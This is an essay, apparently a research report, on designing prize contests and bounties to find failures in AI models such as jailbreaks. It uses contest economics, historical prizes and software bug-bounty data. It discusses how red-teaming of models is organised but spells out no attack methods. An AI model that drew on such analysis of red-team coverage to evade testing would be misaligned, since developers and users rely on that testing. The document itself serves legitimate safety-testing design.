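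Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested this in a laboratory. Each of two players had a balance that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second, and the player who stopped at the higher value won the equivalent of €1.50. Players gambled as the theory predicts, and lost the most when the odds were moderately unfavorable. But they behaved much the same when the researchers removed the contest and, with it, any strategic reason to gamble. Some people apparently enjoy taking risks, which suggests that who enters a contest may matter as much as how the prize money is divided.

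### When any valid find earns the same prize

Many AI prize programs set a standard and pay the same for anything that meets it. If we ignore rivals, a contestant then cares only about the chance of meeting the standard. In the earlier example, if any score of at least 4 counts, the familiar method always qualifies and the unfamiliar one qualifies two times in three. If only scores above 5 count, the familiar method never qualifies and the unfamiliar one qualifies one time in three. A fixed prize therefore encourages risk when safe methods cannot meet the standard and discourages it otherwise. Safe methods probably can't produce a universal jailbreak against a well-defended model, so a prize for one encourages risk, but a contest that accepts any single harmful answer gives people little reason to try anything unusual.

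Paying contestants for each failure they find pushes them toward easy, repeatable ones. Suppose a contestant has 20 hours and can produce a valid variation on a known attack every two hours. At $500 each, ten variations earn $5,000. If the same 20 hours gave a 2% chance of finding a rare failure, the reward for it would have to be $250,000 to be equally attractive. If the sponsor treated the ten variations as one failure mode and paid for it once, a $25,000 reward would be enough, provided the contestant had no other easy failures to move on to. A contest that ranks people by how many attacks succeed creates the same problem, even if it doesn't pay for each one.

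Rivals can affect a contestant's choice of method even when every find pays the same. Suppose two people are looking for one failure, and a random draw decides who gets the prize if both find it. A popular method has a 40% chance of working, and it works either for both of them or for neither. An unusual method has an independent 24% chance. If both people use the popular method, each wins 20% of the time. Someone who switched to the unusual method would win only 19.2% of the time, so neither switches. But a switch would raise the chance that somebody finds the failure from 40% to 54%. The gain would go to the other person, whose chance of winning would rise from 20% to 35%.

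Dasgupta and Maskin prove that this bias toward similar projects holds generally when research has only two possible outcomes, success or failure. They applied the result to their own profession, writing that academics "work on projects which are far too similar."

The bias weakens in a larger crowd. If ten people use the popular method, each wins only 4% of the time, and someone who switches to the unusual method improves their odds if it has more than about a 6% chance of working. If 100 people use the popular method, a 0.7% chance is enough. This helps explain how an open contest can produce attacks that a developer would never have commissioned. But most people who work for money won't think such a small chance at the prize is worth the effort of entering.

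### Ten searchers and two areas

Contestants also choose among kinds of failure. Suppose ten people can each search one of two areas. Each area contains one failure, which a searcher finds with probability 0.5 in the easy area and 0.05 in the hard one. As in the model by Gersbach and colleagues, a lot decides who receives the prize if several people find the same failure. If n people search an area where the detection probability is q, each of them wins with probability

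(1 − (1 − q)^n) ÷ n.

With ten people in the easy area, each has a 9.99% chance of winning. Someone who moved to the hard area would have no rivals there, but would win only 5% of the time. So if the prizes are equal, all ten search the easy area. They find its failure 99.9% of the time and never find the one in the hard area.

The sponsor can draw searchers away from the easy failure by raising the prize for the hard one. The table shows how searchers are divided between the two when nobody would gain by switching. The last column shows the expected total payout as a multiple of the prize for the easy failure.

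| Hard prize ÷ easy prize | Searchers in easy area | Searchers in hard area | Chance of finding easy failure | Chance of finding hard failure | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 99.8% | 5.0% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 99.2% | 14.3% | 1.42 |
| 4.3 | 5 | 5 | 96.9% | 22.6% | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 50.0% | 37.0% | 4.20 |

The prize for the hard failure has to be about twice as large as the prize for the easy one to attract a single contestant, and about 4.3 times as large to make the two areas equally attractive when five people search each. Moving five of the ten contestants from the easy area to the hard one lowers the chance of finding the easy failure by only three percentage points and raises the chance of finding the hard one from zero to 23%.

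A manager of ten hired testers can assign five people to each area without changing anyone's pay. If the two failures are equally harmful, the manager does slightly better by assigning four people to the easy area and six to the hard one. The testers then find an average of 1.20 failures, compared with 1.00 in the contest with equal prizes. If the hard failure is ten times as harmful, the manager does best by assigning nine people to look for it.

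Setting prizes in proportion to harm helps, but it doesn't always divide contestants between areas in the best way. When the hard failure is ten times as harmful as the easy one, and so pays ten times as much, contestants divide themselves just as the manager would. When it is 4.3 times as harmful, they split evenly, whereas the manager would send two people to the easy area and eight to the hard one, which prevents about 13% more harm.

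Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, explain the general reason. Suppose one researcher working alone solves a problem with probability p₁, and two together solve it with probability p₂, which is less than twice p₁ because their successes overlap. The problem is worth H, and another problem that nobody is working on is worth L. Society gains from putting a second researcher on the first problem only if

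(p₂ − p₁)H > p₁L.

But the researcher, who expects half the winnings, will join whenever

p₂H/2 > p₁L.

The second condition is easier to meet. It counts winnings that would otherwise have gone to the colleague.

Hopenhayn and Squintani find that when there are many researchers and many problems, competition draws too many people to problems with a high expected return for each researcher. Some of these problems are simply easy, so the theory predicts that contestants will crowd around the failures they expect to find quickly. In their rough calculation, where a few problems are far more valuable than the rest, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20% more value than competition does. They also cite Lee (2020), who found that a valuable innovation can attract too few researchers if it is difficult, as finding a rare and dangerous AI failure is.

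The losses grow when people can move from problem to problem. Someone who solves a problem forces everyone else working on it to start again elsewhere, and has no reason to consider their wasted preparation. Hopenhayn and Squintani think such effects could be orders of magnitude larger than the loss from a one-time misallocation. They attribute the losses to the fact that nobody owns an unsolved problem, and suggest subsidies for research that is less profitable or less likely to succeed. An AI contest organizer could apply both ideas by letting people reserve an area for a few days, or by paying a small fee for documented work in areas that few have chosen.

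Putting everyone on one problem can sometimes be the best plan. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a version of Bryan and Lemus's (2017) framework in which researchers switch problems freely and never duplicate one another's work. In that case, all of them should work on the most valuable problem and then move to the next. A hired team that shares its notes comes closer to those conditions than contestants who keep their methods secret.

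A manager's power to assign people is less useful if the manager doesn't know which areas are promising, and a sponsor that sets separate prizes needs much the same knowledge. Hired testers may also favor failures that are easy to find if they need results to win their next contract, since a month without a finding looks the same whether they took on a hard problem or did very little. Paying testers for their time removes the penalty for finding nothing only if the sponsor judges the search by something other than its findings.

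### The cost of not coordinating

A manager with 100 people can cover 100 areas by assigning one person to each. If each person instead picks an area at random, a given area goes unvisited with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so they visit about 63 areas on average. About 300 people would have to pick at random to visit 95 areas.

Real contestants do worse than this if they prefer the same areas. If 80% of the hundred people choose among 20 popular areas and the rest choose among the other 80, they visit only about 37 areas, including nearly all of the popular ones and fewer than a quarter of the others.

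Erat and Krishnan (2012), in *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, offer an explanation for this clustering, which observers have noticed in real design contests. In their model, the breadth of the search grows only with the logarithm of the number of searchers. If breadth is proportional to the logarithm, going from 10 searchers to 100 doubles it, and doubling it again takes 10,000. An organizer who wants a broader search may therefore gain more from changing the awards or the problem description than from advertising for more entrants.

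*Inducing Variety*, by Letina and Schmutzler, examines how awards affect the variety of approaches suppliers try. In its model, two suppliers each choose an approach, represented by a point on a line from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the ideal approach beforehand, but approaches near the middle are at least as likely to be ideal as those near the ends. The closer a supplier is to the ideal, the better its result. If the buyer offers a fixed prize for the better result, both suppliers choose the middle.

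Suppose every point is equally likely to be ideal and the suppliers start at 0.25 and 0.75. Each wins half the time. If the first moves to just below 0.75, it wins nearly three-quarters of the time, because it is then closer to almost every point below 0.75. The second has the same incentive to move inward, so both end up in the middle. The buyer would prefer them to stay at 0.25 and 0.75, where the better approach is 0.125 from the ideal on average, compared with 0.25 when both are in the middle.

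Letina and Schmutzler's solution is a bonus tournament. Once everyone has seen the results, each supplier asks for either a low price or a high one, and the buyer chooses the better combination of quality and price. A supplier can win at the high price only if its result is better by at least the difference between the two prices. That gives suppliers a reason to try different approaches, since similar ones rarely produce a gap that large. An AI contest could pay a bonus for a finding that is much more severe than any other submitted, although judges would have to measure severity well enough for contestants to trust the comparison.

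Fixed prizes may harm variety less in a large contest than this model implies. With two suppliers, exactly half of the contestants win, and Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler find no advantage in differing from the others at that proportion. When one contestant in a hundred wins, they find that contestants should try to differ. This assumes that contestants have an unusual approach available and can use it without lowering the average quality of their work, so a crowd that knows only a few published methods will still cluster around them.

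### Blind spots that a team shares

A hired team avoids much of this duplication, but its members tend to have similar training and may all miss the same thing. Suppose each member of a team of five has a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen failure. If their successes are independent, the team finds it 67% of the time. Now suppose instead that half of all failures lie in a blind spot that the whole team shares. Each member has a 40% chance of finding any other failure and no chance of finding these, so the average is still 20%. The team's chance of success is now

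0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 46%.

The team of five has a 46% chance of success, the same as about 2.8 independent searchers with a 20% chance each. Doubling the team to ten raises its chance only to just under 50%, equivalent to about 3.1 independent searchers, and adding more similar recruits cannot raise it above 50%.

Adding a sixth member with the same blind spot raises the original team's chance of success only from 46% to 48%, while adding an outsider whose 20% chance of success is independent of the team's raises it to 57%. The chance of attracting such an outsider is the best argument for accepting the waste that comes with a crowd. A sponsor could also hire for variety, but people who share a blind spot will have trouble noticing which expertise they lack.

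Members of a crowd can also share blind spots, for instance when a contest runs only in English. If a few skilled people find most of the failures, the crowd's effective size may be close to the size of that group.

### What contestants see of one another

Contestants can see from a leaderboard how well their rivals are doing, which can change the risks they take. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) concludes that a contestant in a weak position should choose the riskiest method available, that one in a strong position should choose the safest, and that intermediate risks are sometimes best for those in between. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two contestants can see who is ahead and may choose a risky move. Only the one who is behind takes it when its return is low, but both take it when the return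 is high enough.

A visible ranking could therefore lead the strongest contestants to protect their lead with reliable attacks, while weaker contestants try attacks that are less likely to work. This is a problem if the strongest contestants are also the best at finding rare failures. A sponsor could offer a separate prize for severity, so that someone leading on the number of attacks still has a reason to take risks.

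Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, tested how information about peers affects risk-taking. Participants in groups of five saw 15 face-down cards and had to guess whether most were red or green. They could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each guess, but only 100 cards in each block of the game. Turning over fewer cards per guess allowed more guesses but made each one less reliable. A participant's score was the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones.

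In a task where participants guessed the colors of cards, those who competed for pay took less risk than those paid for their own score when they learned nothing about the others. When they could see the others' choices or scores, competition was associated with more risk. They also took more risk as the gap between their scores and other people's grew. Whether contests encourage risk may therefore depend on whether contestants know how they compare with others, although guessing card colors is very different from designing an attack on an AI model.

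Contestants could also use this information to copy each other. Brookins and colleagues found no evidence of imitation when participants saw only how much risk others were taking. A leaderboard that also shows which areas or methods are producing wins gives contestants more to copy, and could lead them all to try the same thing. An organizer can make this less likely by publishing total scores during the contest and methods only afterward. But announcing which failures people have already found can save others from finding them again. The organizer has to choose whether to encourage people to build on a discovery or to look elsewhere.

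### Estimating what remains unfound

Duplicate reports waste effort, but they help the sponsor judge how much remains undiscovered. Many failures probably remain if almost every report is new. Once almost every report repeats an earlier one, searchers of this kind have probably found most of what they can.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied repetition among 1,368 ideas in five sets, produced by people who typically did not know what others had proposed. They used the repetition to estimate that there were about 1,000 distinct ideas in the narrowest subject and more than 2,000 in the broader ones. They also found that ideas with many close neighbors tended to be more valuable, while the most unusual ideas were generally not the best. The comparison with AI failures is loose, since the value of a product idea depends partly on how many people want it.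 But attackers are also likely to find a failure that many people find independently, so a developer should not dismiss duplicate reports as unimportant.

The Good–Turing rule gives a simple estimate of how much is left. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a contest has received 200 valid reports, and 30 kinds of failure appear exactly once among them. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

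30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

Any one of the 200 reports, had it arrived last, would have revealed a new kind of failure only if none of the other 199 described the same kind. This is true of 30 of the 200 reports, so a similar share of future reports should reveal new kinds of failure if the search continues in the same way.

The 15% is a share of reports, not of kinds of failure, so it could reflect a few undiscovered kinds that are fairly easy to find or hundreds that are very hard to find. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a rough lower limit on the number of undiscovered kinds, which is the square of the number reported exactly once, divided by twice the number reported exactly twice. If 15 kinds were reported twice, along with the 30 reported once, the limit would be 900 ÷ 30, or 30 undiscovered kinds. Neither estimate measures harm, and a small chance that the next report reveals a new kind would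 not reassure a developer if that kind might be catastrophic.

Herding makes a search look more complete than it is. Suppose someone publishes a successful method and contestants submit 200 more reports of a familiar failure. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to 7.5%, although nobody has explored anything new. The new figure may correctly predict what this crowd will submit next, but it gives little information about what an attacker who ignores the published method would find.

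Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If the 200 reports covered 90 kinds of failure and the organizer kept only one report of each, all 90 would appear exactly once and the rule would predict that every future report will be new. Contestants can cause a milder version of this error if they expect no reward for duplicates and so don't submit failures they think someone else has reported. If half of the repeated reports in the example were never submitted, the estimate would rise to at least 26%. Bug bounty platforms record many duplicates, but they have no record of the reports that searchers decided not to send.

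The estimate also depends on how judges define a kind of failure. It will be high if they treat each wording of an attack as a separate kind, because many kinds will then appear only once, and close to zero if they group everything under a few broad headings, because hardly any will. To get a useful estimate, an organizer has to fix the categories before the contest and keep every duplicate, but count no more than one report of each kind from any person or team. Calculating the estimate separately for each area would also help, because thousands of repeated reports about easy failures can otherwise hide that almost nobody looked for hard ones.

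## What historical prizes show about contests and hired experts

Governments, learned societies and companies have run prize contests for three centuries. Contestants have often spent far more than the prize, and at least one sponsor argued with the winner for years over what counted as winning. Economists' models don't fit this history well, because they usually assume that contestants work for the prize money and that everyone can recognize a winning entry.

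### The Longitude rewards

In 1714, sailors out of sight of land had no reliable way to find their longitude, or east–west position. That year the British Parliament passed an Act, transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich, that offered £10,000 for a method accurate to 60 geographical miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30 miles. Parliament also required, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* notes, that the method be "practicable and useful at sea," which was harder to judge than a distance.

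Good proposals were slow to arrive. According to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), the commissioners who judged the longitude rewards rejected more than a hundred weak ones over 23 years before they held a formal meeting. They met in 1737 to discuss a sea clock by John Harrison, who seems to have learned his trade without a formal apprenticeship. Sailors can use a clock set to home-port time to find their longitude, because each hour of difference from local time corresponds to 15 degrees.

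The commissioners granted Harrison £500 at that first meeting, half of it in advance, and kept paying for improved versions of his timekeeper. A Navy account held by Royal Museums Greenwich lists £8,500 in longitude payments up to January 1765, several of them to Harrison. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, his fourth timekeeper, H4, was off by less than ten miles on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The top reward allowed an error of up to 30 miles.

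The commissioners then wanted to know whether anyone else could build a timekeeper like H4. An Act of 1765 promised Harrison half of the £20,000 for explaining how H4 worked. He would get the rest, less what he had already received, only when other makers had produced similar timekeepers. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* reports that Harrison and his son thought they had already earned the full reward and that the commissioners had unfairly changed the rules. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about testing, disclosure and replication, with accusations of self-interest. Harrison appealed to George III, and in 1773 Parliament awarded him £8,750, which according to Royal Museums Greenwich was £1,250 less than he and his son believed they were owed.

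The commissioners had good reason to want other makers to learn the design, since a timekeeper that only one man in his seventies could make would not have helped many ships. But nobody had told contestants in 1714 that they would have to teach their rivals. A sponsor of an AI contest can avoid a similar dispute by stating in advance how often an attack must work and who must be able to repeat it.

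A contract signed in 1714 would probably have gone to astronomers, because Isaac Newton, who advised on the longitude problem, preferred astronomical methods. Such a contract might also have succeeded, since Tobias Mayer's tables of the Moon's motion later provided a second workable method, which the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, considered cheaper and better tested than Harrison's. By 1737 the commissioners knew whom to pay, and their grants to Harrison resembled a research contract. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) argues that the prize brought in key inventors while the progress payments made their research possible. As in Wright's theory of prizes, the reward attracted someone whom the sponsor would not have known to hire. But rewards made up only £53,000 of the roughly £157,000 that the Board of Longitude spent before it closed in 1828,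 according to Cambridge Digital Library.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England's prizes provide a much larger sample. From 1839, the society announced prizes for farm machinery a year before each annual show, then tested the entries. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the hundred years after 1839.

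The Society usually named the type of machine it wanted and measured how well each entry worked. At plow trials, its engineer measured the force needed to pull each plow with an instrument he had invented. In 1877 the judges withheld the gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough. The next year they gave it to an improved machine from the American firm McCormick. The judges could also reward inventions that nobody had asked for. The Society scheduled 205 silver medals in the years studied, but its judges awarded 498.

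The typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and a winner could advertise the Society's approval. Prize money can't have been the main attraction. Cash prizes averaged about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses.

Brunt and colleagues estimated that doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and adding one medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more. For a given number of prizes, larger prizes did not increase entry. An AI developer with a fixed budget might therefore attract more people with many modest awards and public recognition than with one large sum, although jailbreaks, unlike farm machines, normally have no ready market.

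More entries do not necessarily mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They detected no effect of the prizes over the whole century. They found one only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its categories on a fixed three-year cycle, so it could not favor fields that were already booming. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, whereas doubling the prize money was associated with only about 1% more. The fixed cycle makes this better causal evidence than most studies of prizes offer, but the period is short, and inventors who knew the schedule may have delayed patenting until their category's year.

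Prizes can also move effort from one problem to another without increasing the total. The 2011 paper concluded that such shifts could not explain the rise in patents, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), states that they could explain part of it. A sponsor looking for one kind of AI failure might be glad to divert searchers from other kinds, but it should not count all of their work as additional.

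The Society spent far more on judging than on prizes. Its trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, while the cash it awarded over the century averaged roughly £150 per show. The prizes drew a great deal of work from manufacturers who wanted to compare their machines in public, though the same money would have paid for little engineering under contract. The expense of running the trials eventually forced the Society to hold fewer of them.

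### Two races to space

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a spacecraft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won the prize in October 2004. Scaled Composites, an experienced aircraft company, built the spacecraft with more than $20 million from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million pursuing the prize. If every team had the same chance of winning, each could expect to win about $385,000, yet the average team spent nearly $4 million. Standard models of contests do not predict losses this large. Entrants must have badly overestimated their chances or valued something besides the prize, such as fame or a future business in space tourism.

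The prize was a bargain for its sponsor because Allen, a rich backer, wanted to win. A $10 million contract would have covered less than half of what he spent. But the prize didn't uncover an unknown outsider, since anyone choosing a contractor would have considered Scaled Composites.

The same foundation then ran the Google Lunar X Prize, with $30 million in total prizes. The first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 meters and send back high-definition video would win $20 million. The contest opened in 2007, and the organizers extended the deadline several times, but no team had launched when it expired in March 2018. The sponsor never paid out the main prize, though in 2015 it had paid a little over $5 million to teams that had passed technical milestones.

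A $20 million prize was too small for a private Moon landing. SpaceIL, one of the finalists, spent about $100 million on a craft that crashed on the Moon in 2019. NASA has since bought private Moon landings under contract for similar amounts. Astrobotic, another former contestant, had a contract worth about $108 million, but its craft failed to reach the lunar surface in 2024. Firefly Aerospace landed successfully the following year under a contract worth about $100 million. The contracts produced a landing, which the prize had not, but NASA also had to pay for failures.

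The unclaimed prize for a Moon landing mainly showed that the reward was too small for the cost and the odds of success. Nobody took it as evidence that a landing was impossible. If a $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak goes unclaimed, that may also mean the reward was too small.

### Netflix and the limits of a precise target

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. It published about 100 million customer ratings and asked contestants to predict others it kept hidden. More than 40,000 teams registered, and about 5,000 submitted predictions.

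Most of the improvement came within a year, when researchers at AT&T reached an 8.43% improvement and won a $50,000 progress prize. They reported more than 2,000 hours of work, so the prize paid them less than $25 an hour. The rest took until 2009, when the AT&T group and an Austrian team teamed up with two engineers from Quebec who were new to the field. A rival alliance matched their score but submitted about 20 minutes later and received nothing.

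Netflix could have obtained most of the gain by hiring the AT&T researchers, who were known experts. The two engineers would have been harder to find, but Netflix turned out not to need the last part of the improvement. It adapted two methods from the first year's winning entry and never deployed the full final entry. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the additional accuracy did not justify the effort, and by then the company was focusing on streaming.

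The Netflix Prize scored contestants on how accurately they predicted past ratings, and they kept improving accuracy well beyond the point where it was useful. The contest also put customers' privacy at risk. Researchers showed that they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous ratings, and Netflix canceled a planned second contest after a privacy lawsuit.

### Crowds against experts on the same problem

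None of these cases gave a crowd and a group of experts the same problem at the same time. The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013). Immune cells assemble antibody genes from shorter segments and add mutations along the way, and biologists need software to work out which segments went into each gene. The researchers removed all the biology from the problem and posted it on TopCoder as a puzzle about strings of letters. Contestants had two weeks to compete for a $6,000 prize pool, and their entries were scored on a combination of accuracy and speed.

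Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted programs. None was a computational biologist. Sixteen contestants beat the laboratory's program, which identified 77% of segments correctly, and 30 beat MegaBLAST, a standard government tool, which scored 72%. Eight reached 80%, close to the highest accuracy possible on the test data. On a million sequences, the three fastest programs finished in 16 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for the laboratory's program and more than four hours for MegaBLAST.

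Contestants reported spending 2,684 hours in total, so the prize pool paid about $2.24 an hour. A sponsor who had hired one of the 122 contestants at random would have had a 13% chance of beating the laboratory's accuracy, and would have needed to hire about 16 for a 90% chance. At an assumed $50 an hour for the average contestant's 22 hours, hiring 16 would have cost about $17,600, nearly three times the prize pool.

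This is strong evidence that a crowd can beat what experts have already built, but weaker evidence that it would beat experts who were also trying to win. The laboratory's program and MegaBLAST were existing software, and their developers had not spent two weeks improving them for this scoring rule. The $6,000 also leaves out the researchers' work in restating the problem, building three sets of test data and devising the score. *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three more contests that improved on established algorithms, but it presents them as examples of success, so they cannot show how often such contests fail.

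In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) count unsolved problems as well as solved ones. They studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them. Outsiders solved 49, or 29.5%. The average prize was just under $30,000. On average, about 241 people read the details of a problem and ten submitted a solution.

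Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 to 7, and each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Women, whom the study treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were also more likely to win, but only seven of the winners who responded were women. With so few winners, neither estimate is precise. The effect of distance was not statistically significant by the usual standards when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams.

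About 65% of respondents had doctorates, and people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. Nearly three-quarters of winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. The typical winner thus seems to have been a specialist who recognized that a method from one field would work in another. In AI testing, the equivalent could be a lawyer or con artist who uses a kind of persuasion that no security engineer has tried.

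Outsiders also had an advantage because the firms chose problems that their in-house chemists had failed to solve. The methods chemists know are less likely to work on such problems, so someone from another field has a better chance by comparison. The study therefore supports holding a contest after experts have run out of ideas, but it doesn't show that outsiders would do better on a problem nobody has tried.

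### Who is missing from the record

Famous prizes are a poor sample of all prizes. Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had all offered longitude prizes before 1714, but hardly anyone cites them as lessons in rewarding innovation. Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the favorite historical examples, including the Longitude rewards, may be misleading case studies. Sponsors still run contests that few people remember. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, counted 814 contests run by US government agencies between 2010 and 2020, in an archive they say is incomplete.

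Prize records can also omit the best work. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts in London, found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them instead of competing for prizes. The Society refused to reward patented inventions for a time, which must explain some of this. Still, judging prizes only by their entries leaves out inventors who had better options.

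The accounts rarely include the losers' time either. If the hours that Jeppesen and Lakhani's respondents reported are typical of all submissions, people spent around 60,000 hours on the 166 InnoCentive problems, with more than 85% of those hours going to solutions that earned nothing. At the average prize, the 49 solved problems would have paid about $1.5 million, or about $24 per hour worked. A sponsor that ignores the unpaid hours will see a prize as far cheaper than a contract. Contestants who enjoyed the work or learned from it may have lost little, but a sponsor can't count on the others to keep returning.

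These omissions matter most for the claim that prizes get more work per dollar than contracts do. They matter less for the claim that prizes find unexpected people, because a few good examples are enough to show that this can happen. How often it happens is uncertain, and InnoCentive's 29.5% is one of the few figures that include failures.

### When there may be nothing to find

Judges can usually check an AI failure once somebody produces one, just as the Royal Agricultural Society could watch a reaper at work. The analogy is weaker when nobody wins. If an invention prize goes unclaimed, the sponsor knows it has no invention, but a developer whose jailbreak prize goes unclaimed can't tell from that alone whether the model is safe or has a failure nobody found.

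Contestants looking for AI failures also get less guidance. Entrants in TopCoder's antibody contest submitted an average of more than five versions each and could see their scores improve. Someone looking for a rare failure may see a thousand refusals and not learn whether they are getting closer. The failure may not exist, whereas every antibody sequence in the contest had a right answer. The success of crowds on scored problems is therefore most relevant to AI contests that give partial credit, such as one that counts how many of ten forbidden questions an attack gets the model to answer.

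Sponsors also differ in how much they want someone to win. Parliament wanted someone to find the longitude, and Netflix wanted better recommendations. A developer preparing to release a model may prefer to announce that nobody broke it. The developer also usually writes the rules, decides what contestants can see and judges the entries. Even the longitude commissioners, who wanted a solution, argued with Harrison for more than a decade. The Royal Agricultural Society did not make the machines it tested, and manufacturers objected in 1855 that its prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition." An organization similarly independent of AI developers would have less reason to hope that contestants find nothing.

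Crawford and Wulkan describe how DARPA, the US defense research agency, dealt with the problem of an unknown target in its Cyber Grand Challenge by planting the failures itself. It built a closed computer network full of software flaws, and seven teams, chosen from more than a hundred applicants, entered machines that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes, including $750,000 for each finalist to build its machine. The Department of Defense then gave the winning team contracts worth $8 million and $45 million, so the contest also helped the department decide whom to hire.

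An AI developer could plant a few known failures in a test version of a model and count how many a crowd and a hired team each find. The counts would let the developer estimate how likely each group is to find a given failure, which an ordinary contest cannot do. But the developer's staff would have to think of the failures they plant, so the test could underrate a crowd whose main advantage is finding failures the staff had not thought of.

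## What software bug bounties show about outsiders, insiders and paid testers

Netscape began paying outsiders to report flaws in its web browser in 1995, and many large software companies now run bug bounties. Their own engineers also search these products for bugs, so researchers can use bug records to compare what insiders and outsiders find in the same code, which historical prizes seldom allow.

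### Why different finds matter more than more finds

An outsider's report is most valuable when it describes a flaw that the company's staff would have missed and an attacker would have found. Suppose one crowd reports 40 flaws, but the staff would have found 38 of them in time anyway. Another crowd reports only ten, including eight that the staff would have missed. The second crowd does four times as much good, although a sponsor that counts valid reports would prefer the first.

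Security reports on two browsers suggest that outsiders find different types of flaw than insiders do. Researchers sorted 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox by whether they came from inside or outside the organization. They also looked at the flaws that attackers had exploited. The types of flaw differed significantly among the three groups. Bounties therefore complemented the internal teams' work, but bounty hunters did not concentrate on the types of flaw that attackers exploited. A sponsor could narrow that gap by paying more for those types.

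The researchers also measured how often someone found a flaw that somebody else had already reported, and the rates ranged from about 4% to 12%. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) explains that governments need such figures too, because an agency that keeps a flaw secret risks somebody else finding and misusing it.

When the rediscovery rate is low, an attacker probably would not have found the flaw a hunter has just reported, so fixing it may prevent little harm. But few repeats also suggest, by the logic of Good–Turing estimation, that many flaws remain. The measured rate probably understates the true rate, because nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version of the software once the company has fixed it.

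### What bounties cost compared with salaries

The best-known cost comparison dates from 2013. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or $3,000 each. Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, so most were found in other ways.

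SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* quotes the study's comparison with staff. The Chrome program cost $485 a day and the Firefox program $658, while a developer on a browser security team cost around $500, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead. But the programs' daily figures include weekends. A developer who costs $150,000 a year costs about $411 per calendar day, so the Chrome program cost about the same as 1.2 developers and the Firefox program about the same as 1.6.

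For that money, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, whereas its most prolific internal researcher had found 263 flaws. An average employee would presumably have found fewer. But the program costs cover only rewards, not the work of the engineers who read and reproduced the reports. The comparison also leaves out the work staff did to fix and prevent flaws. It is good evidence that bounties were a cheap addition to a security team, but it doesn't show that they could have replaced one.

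Bounties were cheap partly because most hunters earned little. The typical recipient in either program received only one reward, and Finifter and colleagues concluded that hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three successful hunters. They used the bounties to find talent, much as the US Department of Defense used the Cyber Grand Challenge.

More recent figures come from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organizations. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson used data collected around the start of 2019 to estimate that an average program cost $83,950 a year and received 156 valid reports, about 13 of them critical. They put the first-year cost of hiring a London software engineer at $65,133, so a program costs about as much as 1.3 engineers, although an ordinary software engineer is a poor substitute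 for a specialist in finding flaws. Costs varied widely. PayPal's new program was spending $3,766 a day, mostly because hunters had found many critical flaws.

### Bounties and paid testers

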